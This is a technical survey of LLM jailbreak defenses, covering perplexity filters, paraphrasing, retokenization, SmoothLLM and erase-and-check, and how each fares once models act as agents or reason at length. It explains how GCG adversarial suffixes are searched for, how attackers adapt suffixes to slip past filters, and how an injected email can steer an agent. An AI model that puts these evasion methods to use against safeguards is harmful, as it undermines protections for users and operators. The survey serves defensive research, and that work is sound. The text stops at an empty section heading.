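# Misuse defenses designed for single-turn chat, and how they fared with agents and reasoning models

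## The defenses, the chat exchange they were built for, and what agents changed

Companies that offer chatbots train their language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for malware, fraud schemes or weapons. Misuse occurs when a user deliberately seeks such help and gets it. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help that its developer trained it, or set it up, to refuse. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain. In 2023 and 2024 researchers proposed many defenses against jailbreaks and tested most of them on a single exchange, in which the user sends one message and the model sends one reply. The researchers then checked whether the reply contained the forbidden help.

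Much of the work people now give models differs from single-turn chat. An agent is a model that repeatedly calls tools, such as a search engine or a command line, and reads the results until it finishes a task. A reasoning model writes out extended reasoning before it answers. How well the older defenses carry over to these systems depends on the assumptions behind their tests.

### Jailbreaks and adversarial suffixes

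Until mid-2023, people wrote most jailbreaks by hand, for instance by inventing a scene that led the model to comply with a harmful request. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated this in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), leaves the harmful request unchanged and uses a search program to find an adversarial suffix, usually a string of gibberish, to append to it.

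The search needs a goal that a computer can score, and Zou and colleagues chose the opening of the reply. A suffix scores better if it makes the model more likely to begin with a sentence agreeing to the request, because a model that has started by agreeing tends to carry on. The program begins with a suffix of 20 tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes). Testing every possible token swap at every position would take too long, so the program uses the model's gradients, which estimate how much each swap would help, to draw up a shortlist. It tries a random sample from the shortlist on the model, keeps the best swap and starts again. With 500 rounds and 512 candidates in each, one suffix takes about 256,000 trials.

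Computing gradients requires access to a model's weights, but Zou and colleagues found that suffixes optimized on open models also worked on closed commercial ones. They optimized the suffixes on several open models and several requests at once. Over 388 harmful requests, at least one of their suffixes worked in 86.6% of cases on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. Those rates are for the models of 2023, but the attack remained useful for defense research after that because it was public and automatic and gave everyone the same thing to defend against. Its strings are also conspicuous because they look like nothing a person would write.

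### Where the defenses act

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, distinguish model-level defenses, which alter the model itself by further training, from system-level defenses, which leave the model unchanged and add something around it. Most of the chat-era proposals discussed here are system-level, and these act in one of three places.

Detectors check the input for signs of an attack and block the message if they find any. The best-known is the perplexity filter, which uses a language model to measure how improbable a text is and rejects text that is too improbable. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) used this filter to reject GCG suffixes.

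Rewriting changes the input before it reaches the main model. A second model may paraphrase the message, or a program may split its words into different tokens (retokenization) or alter characters at random. These methods all depend on a GCG suffix failing when its exact string changes, while an honest question keeps its meaning.

The remaining place for a defense is a separate guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, which labels text going into or out of the main model as safe or unsafe. A guard model has learned to recognize harmful content, so it can catch attacks that don't look strange, but only if it can read the content. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a jailbroken model could help the user evade an output filter by encoding its answer, so they recommend combining filters with defenses inside the model.

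### Rates and thresholds

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the harmful result. Mazeika and colleagues write it as

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where y is the harmful behavior that the attacker wants, x₁ to x_N are the N inputs that the attack produced, f(xᵢ) is the model's reply to one of them, and c is a classifier that returns 1 if the reply exhibits the behavior and 0 if it does not. A defense aims to push this number down.

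Any defense can stop every attack by blocking everything, so researchers also need to measure its false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it flags or blocks. When the system refuses harmless requests as a result, researchers call this over-refusal.

Most detectors produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which a message counts as an attack. Suppose an operator tests a filter on 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless messages. At a low threshold, it stops 95 attacks and flags 100 harmless messages, so the attack success rate is at most 5% and the false-positive rate is 10%. At a higher threshold, it stops 80 attacks and flags 10 harmless messages, so the attack success rate is at most 20% and the false-positive rate is 1%. Which threshold is better depends partly on how rare attacks are. If a service receives a million messages, of which 100 are attacks, the low threshold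 produces about 100,000 false alarms to stop 95 attacks, while the high one produces about 10,000 to stop 80.

The attack success rate also depends on the attacker. A static attack, such as a list of old jailbreaks, exists before the defense is known. An adaptive attack is built against the particular defense. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that only adaptive attacks measure robustness, because security depends on the strongest attacker, not the average one. They found that papers on defenses commonly reuse fixed sets of published jailbreaks, or run a general-purpose search such as GCG without adjusting it to the defense. A low success rate in such a test is only a lower bound on what a determined attacker would achieve.

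### The standard test

By 2024 researchers had settled on a common form of test, and two benchmarks wrote it down. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, state the attacker's task in one line:

find P such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True

P is a prompt, LLM(P) is the model's reply, and G is the harmful goal. The JUDGE function determines whether the reply serves the goal. The test therefore consists of one harmful request from a fixed list, one reply and one verdict.

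JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests, each with a harmless twin on the same topic. One asks for the business model of a fake charity that enriches its founder, and its twin asks for a description of businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. The twins show whether a defense merely reacts to alarming words. HarmBench is larger, with 510 harmful behaviors, and it standardizes details that earlier papers had left open, including the length of the reply under evaluation. Mazeika and colleagues found that this setting alone could change the measured success rate by up to 30%, so rates from different papers were hardly comparable.

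The judge was a weak point from the start. In the early experiments it was a list of about thirty phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". Jain and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of them, so even a rambling, useless reply could count as a success. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 prompts and replies. The phrase-matching judge agreed with the experts 56.0% of the time and marked 64.2% of the harmless cases as jailbreaks. Llama-3-70B, a large language model given a suitable prompt, agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time. Success rates from 2023 that rely on phrase lists are therefore somewhat suspect, and those from later papers less so.

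### How an agent works

An agent consists of a model and an ordinary program around it, which developers call a harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, a structured request to run a program, a search or some other function. After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message.

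In an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model runs the tests from the command line, and the harness returns the output, which shows three failures. The model then reads two files, edits one of them, and runs the tests again. All three pass, and the model reports the fix to the user in one sentence. The user wrote only six words of what the model read in this session. The model's closing sentence is also a minor part of the session's output, which is mainly the changed file on the user's disk.

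A trajectory is the full record of such a session, including its messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results. It can become very long. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in response to one user message, and each result is added to the prompt. When the prompt approaches the limit of what the model can read at once, Codex replaces it with a shorter set of items that represents the session so far, and the model continues from that.

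The word "turn" has several meanings. OpenAI uses it for everything between a user's message and the agent's final answer, while Anthropic uses it for each round trip inside the agent's loop. In the jailbreak literature, "single-turn" means one user message and one reply.

In the loop, a developer can inspect the user's request, each tool call before it runs, each result before the model reads it, and the final message. Anthropic's toolkit lets developers intercept, modify or block a tool call. A blocked call does not end the session the way a refusal ends a chat exchange. The model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's result, and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

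### What a reasoning model adds

A reasoning model also generates text between the input and the answer. According to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, this text runs from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per response, depending on the problem. The model can reason between tool calls too, so an agent's trajectory may contain many separate stretches of reasoning.

OpenAI's interface does not return this reasoning text. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the corresponding guide for Claude models, explains that customers receive at most a summary written by a different model, and that they cannot switch the reasoning off on several models, including Claude Fable 5.2. A business that builds a product on these models can therefore filter the answer and perhaps a summary, but only the company that operates the model can check the reasoning itself.

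### Six assumptions in the standard test

The standard test describes a chat exchange of 2023 well enough. In doing so it builds in six assumptions.

1. One message holds the whole attack. JailbreakBench's definition contains a single prompt P, and a filter that has read P has read everything that the attacker sent.
2. The user wrote everything the model reads. The developer's own instructions are the one exception, and nobody else contributes any text.
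3. The input is ordinary prose. Harmful requests and harmless controls are mostly short instructions in everyday language, against which a gibberish suffix stands out.
4. The harm lies in the text of the reply. The judge receives the reply and the goal, and nothing else. Chao and colleagues deliberately chose behaviors that a model can carry out by writing text.
5. One check per exchange is enough, so cost hardly matters. A defense that doubles the computation for a reply does so once per question, and the formula for the attack success rate has no term for expense.
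6. The attacker does not adapt. A fixed list of attack strings stays the same whatever defense it meets.

These assumptions are built into the test, and the researchers who used it did not necessarily believe them. Jain and colleagues tried versions of GCG that took the perplexity filter into account. Chao and colleagues wrote that a proper evaluation needs adaptive attacks, and designed their benchmark to accept them. HarmBench includes 100 behaviors that come with a passage of background text, which makes the request longer, but the text is still part of the user's own message.

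### Misuse and indirect prompt injection

Once a model reads web pages, files and email, people other than the user can give it instructions. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model will retrieve. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarize an inbox in which one email contains an instruction to forward private documents to a stranger. The user is the victim of this attack, whereas a user who asks an agent to write a batch of phishing emails is attempting misuse.

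Nasr and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks, in which the user works against the intent of the model's designer, from prompt injections, in which an outsider works against the intent of the user. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, also list the two as separate threats. The boundary is less clear than this suggests, because an attack's route and its aim can vary independently. For example, a user can put a harmful request into a file and have the agent open it. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, therefore classify attacks by aim. They count an injection as a jailbreak only when it gets past an explicit safety policy, which excludes injections that merely divert the agent from one permitted task to another.

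Experiments on injection are still relevant to misuse defenses because developers apply the same filters to tool results and user messages. Filtering tool results makes sense because, as Mia and colleagues observe, a check on the user's first message alone misses whatever enters later through retrieval, memory or tools. A perplexity filter scores text from a chat box and a web page the same way, and a guard model applies the same labels to both. An injection experiment can therefore show how often a filter flags harmless tool output, how much overhead it adds at each step, and whether an attacker can write text that passes it.

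The evidence does not extend to defenses that hold the model to the user's request. Nasr and colleagues tested two of these. Spotlighting marks outside material and tells the model not to obey instructions inside it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Both are reasonable when the user is honest, but in misuse the user is the attacker, and repeating the request only gives the attacker's instructions more weight.

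## Perplexity filters

To score a text, a perplexity filter has a language model, the reference model, read it once and estimate the probability of each token, given the tokens before it. For a text x of t tokens, Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, give the standard definition:

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

The negative logarithm of a token's probability, measured in nats, is small for a predictable token and large for an unlikely one. Perplexity is the exponential of this value's average over the text. A perplexity of 12 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

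A token at 2.5 nats has a probability of about 1 in 12, and a token at 9 nats has a probability of about 1 in 8,100. GCG's search doesn't favor tokens that plausibly follow the ones before them, so most of the suffix is improbable and the average rises steeply.

### The two proposals of 2023

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain and colleagues tested the filter on five open chat models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. They attacked the models with 20-token GCG suffixes, which succeeded 96% of the time on the most vulnerable model, Guanaco, and 79% on Vicuna. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a list of plainly worded harmful requests, so the filter passes harmful requests in ordinary English and flags only what the attacker adds. A second version split the prompt into windows of 10 tokens and rejected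 it if any window's perplexity exceeded that of every window in AdvBench.

The whole-prompt and windowed filters both caught nearly every suffix, but they also flagged ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval. Averaged over the five models, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% of these instructions and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%, reaching 16% on Guanaco. Jain and colleagues called losing one benign query in ten untenable and suggested passing flagged prompts to another defense instead of discarding them.

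They also let the attacker adapt by changing GCG's objective to reward low perplexity as well as an agreeable reply. With a 10% weight on perplexity, suffixes almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. At higher weights, the suffixes no longer worked as jailbreaks. Shortening the suffixes from 20 tokens to 10 raised the attack's success rate from 32% to 52%, and 32% of the 10-token suffixes passed the windowed filter.

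Alon and Kamfonas used GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to measure the perplexity of 1,407 GCG prompts and about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven collections. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts scored above 1,000. However, some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were very short, and a short text has few other tokens to offset an odd one. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that changing "This film is good" to "This film is goodd" raises its GPT-2 perplexity from 137 to 1,045.

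GCG prompts are longer because they consist of a complete request followed by a suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on each prompt's perplexity and length in tokens. They measured performance with the F2 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are genuine and gives more weight to the first. The classifier scored 94.2%, compared with 87.2% for a perplexity threshold of 1,000 alone. It caught 355 of the 359 working GCG prompts in the test set but missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, whose perplexity was similar to that of normal text.

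### Dilution in long inputs

Perplexity is an average over tokens, so the same suffix affects it less in a longer text. Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that ordinary text has an average loss of 2.5 nats per token and a 20-token suffix has an average loss of 9.

| Text | Tokens | Mean nats per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 20 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Request with suffix | 40 | 5.75 | 314 |
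| Tool result | 2,000 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Tool result with suffix | 2,020 | 2.56 | 13.0 |

In the short request, the suffix multiplies the perplexity by about 26. In the tool result, it adds less than one point, far less than the normal difference between two harmless documents, so a filter that scores the whole text has no usable threshold here. A user can exploit this by putting the suffix in a long file.

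Windows solve this part of the problem because the length of the surrounding document no longer matters. A 20-token window that coincides with the suffix has a perplexity of about 8,100. In the worst case, the suffix is split equally between two windows, each with ten ordinary tokens and ten improbable ones. Each window then has a perplexity of 314, still far above 12.2.

Checking text in windows gives the filter more chances to raise a false alarm. A 40-token message has two windows of 20 tokens, and the 2,020-token tool result has 101. If each harmless window has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, and the windows are independent, the filter flags 0.2% of harmless messages but 9.6% of harmless tool results. An agent that reads 200 such results in a session would trigger about 20 false alarms. If the operator raised the threshold until the chance per window was only 0.01%, 87% of harmless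 sessions would still contain at least one false alarm, and more of the milder suffixes would get through. Real windows are not independent, because odd text clusters in certain files, so some users, probably including programmers, would get more false alarms than others.

Windowed filters also tend to fire in the wrong place. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) tested them on suffix attacks, including fluent ones, and found that only 17–46% of their triggers fell inside the suffix. The paper's own detector takes a baseline from the developer's instructions and looks for a sustained change in the model's uncertainty from one token to the next, and 79.6% of its triggers fell inside the suffix. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* (Hu, Wu and colleagues)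 also avoids fixed windows, by looking for contiguous runs of improbable tokens. Both methods locate an unusual passage more precisely, but neither can determine from its unusualness whether it is hostile.

### Code, logs and other harmless oddities

In a chat about recipes or homework, a long run of improbable tokens is good evidence of an attack. Agents routinely read such runs in source code, logs, JSON records, encoded attachments and pages that mix languages. Some of this text is unpredictable by design. For example, software developers label each saved version of a program with an identifier of 40 hexadecimal digits, which are effectively random. No model can guess such a digit with better odds than 1 in 16, which corresponds to a surprisal of 2.8 nats. A token that covers three digits therefore has a surprisal of about 8.3 nats, close to the 9 nats of the suffix in the example. A list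 of these identifiers would set off a windowed filter even without an attack.

The length feature that made Alon and Kamfonas's classifier work doesn't help with agents. In chat, harmless text with high perplexity is usually short, but an agent may read a log file that has high perplexity and is also very long.

A better reference model would reduce the problem. Much code and JSON is repetitive, and a model trained on it may assign it lower perplexity than prose. GPT-2 was trained mainly on web pages, so its scores for log files are unreliable. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) uses perplexity to find traces of intruders in system logs. It trains the reference model on normal logs and gives it earlier entries as context. A similar filter could be built for an agent that always reads the same few formats, but a coding agent opens whatever project the user gives it, so its operator can't collect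 a sample of normal input in advance. Researchers also often keep using old reference models. For example, the perplexity baseline in *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (2026) scores the descriptions of an agent's tools with Vicuna-13B, a chat model from 2023.

No published study appears to report how often a perplexity filter flags harmless code or tool output. Alon and Kamfonas included 10,000 harmless prompts about Python code but published only plots of the scores, with no separate false-positive rate. Google's researchers warn in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) that code, web addresses and mathematics may cause many false alarms.

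Evidence from another type of detector suggests that false-alarm rates on prose are a poor guide to those on agent inputs. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen classifiers trained to detect prompt injection on harmless tool outputs from two agent benchmarks. One of them, ProtectAI v2, flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails. It flagged 30.1% of the tool outputs in one benchmark, which would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks, and 66.9% in the other. Another classifier gave its maximum score to a message confirming a password change. None of the fifteen is a perplexity filter, and some had almost no false alarms, so these rates do not apply to perplexity filters. They do show that the 6.3% and 8.9% from AlpacaEval cannot replace a test on an agent's own inputs.

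### Attacks in fluent prose

The filter also assumes that attacks look odd, which was already false for the handwritten jailbreaks of 2023. Since then, automated attacks have also begun to work without conspicuous strings. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) found that perplexity perfectly separated ordinary prompts from prompts with suffixes not adapted to the filter. When the search accounted for the filter, the attacked prompts had much lower perplexity than the ordinary ones. In *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025), a perplexity threshold of 1,000 cut the success rate of a GCG attack from 64.7% to 1.0%, but reduced that of a set of more natural suffixes only from 76.9% to 76.0%.

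In specialized material, planted text can have lower perplexity than genuine text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) examines documents that an attacker plants in the collection from which a model retrieves its sources. It reports the AUC, the probability that a random planted document has a higher perplexity than a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.548 for general-knowledge questions but 0.197 for financial questions, where the clean documents had a mean perplexity of 20.1 and the planted ones 11.4. A filter strict enough to catch the planted documents would have removed much of the genuine financial text first. *GraphWake* (2026) also found that perplexity thresholds had little effect on manipulative statements in ordinary language, in a community of agents with shared discussions and individual memories.

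These last two experiments concern text planted by third parties, but the filter has just as little to detect when a user asks for malware in a polite, grammatical paragraph.

### The case for keeping the filter

The filter takes little compute, since one pass through GPT-2 is a tiny fraction of the work a large model does on the same text. The Gemini researchers add that the check may need no extra computation, because the main model calculates token probabilities anyway. The filter blocks attackers who copy a published gibberish suffix and do nothing more. Such attackers exist, and stopping them with little compute leaves more resources for defending against other attacks.

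More skilled attackers have to search a smaller set of prompts. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024, revised 2025) measures how much this hinders them. It applies the filter by counting a jailbreak only if its text is sufficiently likely to occur in real writing. It estimates that likelihood with an n-gram model, which counts how often short sequences of tokens occur in a very large body of text. This model does not depend on any particular chatbot, and an operator can look up which sequences led to a rejection.

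Under this rule, the success rate of unadapted gibberish attacks fell to about zero. The researchers then adapted the attacks to stay within the limit. The limit lowered their success rate and increased the computation they needed, but did not stop them. Automated search still produced stronger jailbreaks than methods in which a language model writes the prompt. The successful attacks used many rare token pairs, including pairs typical of code. This is a problem for agents, because an operator who relaxes the filter to allow code also allows more of these attacks.

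The constraint therefore works best on the messages that users type, where the operator can keep it tight. According to the guide *Perplexity Filter (Opt-In)*, the agent software ZeroClaw checks the end of each incoming message before the model receives it. The filter measures how unusual the sequence of character types is, counts punctuation and looks for the mixture of letters, digits and symbols typical of GCG, so it needs no language model of its own. It is off by default to preserve compatibility and keep speed predictable, and it does not cover the files and web pages that the agent opens later.

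How the system responds to an alarm matters as much as where the filter sits. If the system blocks the text, a false alarm can end a task that has already taken an hour. If it sends the passage to a slower, more accurate check, a false alarm uses only some extra computation, so the operator can tolerate far more of them. But a passage in fluent prose never reaches the second check unless something other than perplexity selects it.

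## Paraphrasing, retokenization and random perturbation on code and tool calls

Paraphrasing, retokenization and random perturbation change every input before the main model answers, whereas a perplexity filter only passes or blocks it. These three defenses can work without recognizing an attack, as long as the change breaks an adversarial suffix and leaves an honest request intact. A related procedure, erase-and-check, deletes parts of the input, but only to help a safety filter judge it.

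### The procedures and their results in 2023

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each user message in at most 100 tokens and gave the main model only the paraphrase. This usually removed the suffix added by the GCG attack and left the harmful request in plain words. The attack's success rate fell from 79% to 5% on Vicuna and from 96% to 33% on Guanaco, close to the rates for the same requests without a suffix. Paraphrasing restores a model's own refusals, so it does little for a model that rarely refuses. Alpaca complied with 95% of plain harmful requests, and paraphrasing lowered the attack's success rate on it only from 96% to 88%.

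Paraphrasing lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by about 10%, and by 15% on Guanaco. GPT-3.5 occasionally answered an instruction instead of paraphrasing it, and Vicuna then responded by thanking the user for the information. Jain and colleagues also showed that an attacker with full access to the paraphrasing model can make it reproduce a chosen adversarial string token for token.

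Retokenization splits the same text into different tokens. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single characters and merges frequent pairs until a word such as "studying" is one token. BPE-dropout randomly skips some of these merges, so the model may receive "study" and "ing" instead. With 40% of merges skipped, the suffix attack's success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but rose from 70% to 78% on Falcon. Vicuna's win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares answers with those of a reference model, fell from 54.4% to 47.6%. Vicuna also complied with more harmful requests that had no suffix, 11% instead of 6%. Jain and colleagues suggest that models learn to refuse properly tokenized requests and are worse at refusing unusually tokenized ones.

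Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, proposed random changes to the characters themselves. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt. In each, replace a random q% of the characters with others from an alphabet of 100, which includes punctuation and line breaks.
2. Have the model answer every copy.
3. Label each answer as a jailbreak or not, and take the majority verdict.
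4. Return a random answer from those that agree with the majority.

The vote makes a moderately reliable effect very reliable. If α is the probability that an altered copy does not produce a jailbreak, the defense succeeds with probability

DSP = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N

With α = 0.8 and N = 10, the defense's probability of success is 99.4%. To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix is "k-unstable", which means it fails if at least k of its characters change and works otherwise. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) drops this all-or-nothing assumption and instead assumes that the attack still works after k changes with probability at most ε.

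With more than six copies, SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of GCG from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. Against PAIR, an attack in which another model writes fluent jailbreaks, it only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, 5% perturbation with 20 copies lowered accuracy from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna and from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2. The defense also requires one model query per copy.

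*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check. In its simplest mode, a safety filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter flags any version, the procedure labels the prompt harmful. When an attacker appends a suffix of at most d tokens, one of these versions is the original request, so the suffix can't hide a request that the filter would flag without it. With d = 20 and Llama 2 as the filter, this guarantee covered 92% of the harmful prompts, and the procedure labeled 97% of the safe prompts correctly. With DistilBERT, a small classifier trained for the task, the figures were 100% and 98%.

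### Exact strings

Robey et al. and Jain et al. measured how much these defenses degrade ordinary use on prose, where a typo or a synonym rarely changes the request. An agent also reads strings that must not change, and it copies them from the user's message or a tool result into its next tool call. If a defense has altered a string, the tool call will contain the error.

If each character changes with probability p, a string of n characters survives intact with probability (1 − p)ⁿ:

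| String | Characters | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port number | 4 | 96% | 81% | 66% |
| File name | 12 | 89% | 54% | 28% |
| Identifier of a saved code version | 40 | 67% | 13% | 1.5% |
| SHA-256 hash | 64 | 53% | 3.8% | 0.1% |

Strings such as hashes, file names and port numbers are 1-unstable, in Robey and colleagues' terms, because changing a single character makes them useless. The suffixes they used against Llama 2 averaged about 96 characters, so noise that reliably destroys such a suffix will usually destroy a hash too. An agent may be able to recover a damaged file name by making another tool call to list the folder, but it can't reconstruct a hash from the damaged text, and a wrong port number may look normal.

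SmoothLLM's vote does not fix this damage, because it only compares whether the answers were judged harmful and then returns one answer at random. The chance that this answer comes from a copy with the correct 12-character file name is still only about 28%.

Robey and colleagues also tried a version that uses the altered copies only for the vote. If the vote finds no jailbreak, the model answers the original prompt, so exact strings stay unchanged. On an instruction-following test, this version performed as well as the undefended model, and they reported similar robustness to attacks. But under the published rule, if altering an attack suffix stops it from working, the model refuses most of the altered copies, the vote finds no jailbreak, and the model answers the original prompt with the suffix intact. It would be safer to block a prompt when the model complies with the original but refuses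 most of the altered copies.

Paraphrasing causes errors that are harder to count. Suppose a user gives an agent a shell command that deletes log files older than 30 days from one folder. "Remove the outdated logs" is a reasonable paraphrase in English, but the agent has to guess the folder and the age. Even a paraphrase that keeps both may change a capital letter in an option to lowercase, which can change what the option does.

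A tool call's JSON arguments might include the account number "00417" and a field, `"dry_run": true`, that makes the tool simulate the action instead of performing it. A paraphraser could drop the leading zeros or rename the field "test mode". A strict tool would reject the altered call, but a more lenient one might ignore the unknown field and perform the action.

A code patch contains the lines to remove and add, plus some neighboring lines that the patch program compares with the file. If the paraphraser changes the spacing or a variable name in those neighboring lines, they no longer match, and the program rejects the patch. A change in the new lines is worse because the patch may still apply. For example, replacing "at least 18" with "over 18" in an age check locks out every 18-year-old, though the same change would be a small slip in a conversation.

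Some methods rewrite code without changing its behavior. *CodeMorph* (2025), which rewrites test problems that a model may have seen in training, uses 26 such transformations. Each works only on suitable programs; one for else-if branches, for example, can't be used on a program without them. Because these methods change the program's text, they would still break a patch or change a file's hash. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) treats small changes to a prompt, of the kind SmoothLLM makes deliberately, as an attack because they can make a code model produce faulty or insecure programs.

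Retokenization avoids the problem in principle because it keeps every character of the file name or hash. However, it adds tokens to the input and requires access to the tokenizer, which commercial interfaces generally do not provide. No published study appears to test how accurately an agent copies a hash that has been split into unusual tokens.

Erase-and-check also leaves the main model's input intact, but it can need many more checks on long inputs. Defending against a suffix of up to 20 tokens takes only 21 checks, whatever the length of the text. In a 2,000-token tool result, it takes about 40,000 checks to cover a block of up to 20 tokens inserted anywhere, and about two million to cover two single tokens scattered through the text. Even on the short prompts that Kumar and colleagues tested, covering six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt with the fast classifier.

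The paper also describes versions that need less computation but lack the guarantee. One checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts and detected over 90% of GCG attacks in less than 0.03 seconds each. That test used suffixes, however, and sampling 30% of 40,000 shortened prompts would still require 12,000 checks.

Code may also trigger more false alarms, because deleting a few tokens can make a harmless command look dangerous. For example, removing the last few tokens from a command that deletes the folder /tmp/build can turn it into one that deletes everything on the disk. A filter that correctly flags the shortened command would block the harmless original.

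### Actions that an agent cannot repeat

SmoothLLM needs several answers to the same input. In a chat, this takes only extra computation, because the system can discard nine of ten answers before the user sees them. An agent's answer may be a tool call that sends an invoice, publishes a file or deletes a database. Running ten copies to compare the results would send ten invoices. If the call deletes a database, the first copy would delete it and the other nine would probably return errors, so the vote would compare results from different situations.

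Xu and colleagues point out that agents may execute irreversible tool calls that text filters do not catch, and that researchers have done little systematic work on moving jailbreak defenses from chat to agents. An operator can run each copy in its own sandbox, an isolated environment with duplicate files. This works for a coding task on one machine, but not for a task that involves a bank or a stranger's website. The copies also diverge after a few steps. One may have opened different files from another, so their next actions are responses to different situations.

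Restricting the vote to the agent's final answer avoids repeated actions but leaves the tool calls undefended. Mia and colleagues measured response times four to eleven times as long with SmoothLLM in a small agent. Nearly all of the extra time went to the final answer and almost none to the choice of tool.

Majority votes over whole sessions can work when the agent has to choose from a few fixed answers. In *Aviary* (2024), agents used tools to answer multiple-choice science questions, and a majority vote over several runs raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The vote was meant to improve accuracy, not safety, and answering a multiple-choice question repeatedly does no harm.

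### Voting before execution

A possible fix is to vote on the agent's proposed tool calls before executing any of them. The harness would hold the model's call, collect proposals from several altered copies of the input, and execute at most one call. Some agent software could already accommodate this step. *Agentao* (2026), a program for running agents, separates choosing a tool from running it and gives each proposed call an identifier for permission checks and logs. Nobody appears to have published a test of such a vote as a defense against misuse.

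The vote would have to allow for damaged arguments. Suppose ten copies each lose characters at the 10% rate and the model copies the file name exactly as it appears in each. At least two copies will yield the correct name in about 82% of cases, and the damaged names will rarely match each other, so the most common name is usually right. With a 64-character hash, two correct copies would almost never occur. It is therefore better to execute only the call from the unaltered input and use the copies to test whether that call depends on a fragile string.

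*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) presents RESTA, which adds random noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The model chooses each of the first 20 output tokens by a vote across ten noisy copies, then writes the rest from the unaltered input, so it produces only one answer. On two older chat models, RESTA balanced safety and usefulness better than SmoothLLM. RESTA was not tested with tools. In an agent, it would produce a single tool call, but the first 20 tokens might contain the tool's name and part of a file path, where a copying error matters.

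The vote also adds computation and delay. With ten proposals at every step, a 100-step session needs 1,000 model calls, and the agent has to wait for the slowest proposal each time. The vote also detects only attacks that fail when the text is altered. If a user asks for something harmful in fluent prose, or divides it into steps that look harmless, the model will mostly propose the same action for the altered copies as for the original. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the random characters with rewrites that preserve the meaning. This damages the request less, but a harmful purpose can survive these rewrites too.

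A defense can also test a proposed call by changing the outside material the agent has read and replaying its decision. AttriGuard, which Mia and colleagues describe in their survey, does this to determine whether the user's goal or that material caused the call. The test is useful against indirect prompt injection but not against misuse, because a call that serves the user's own harmful goal passes.

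### Rewriting retrieved prose

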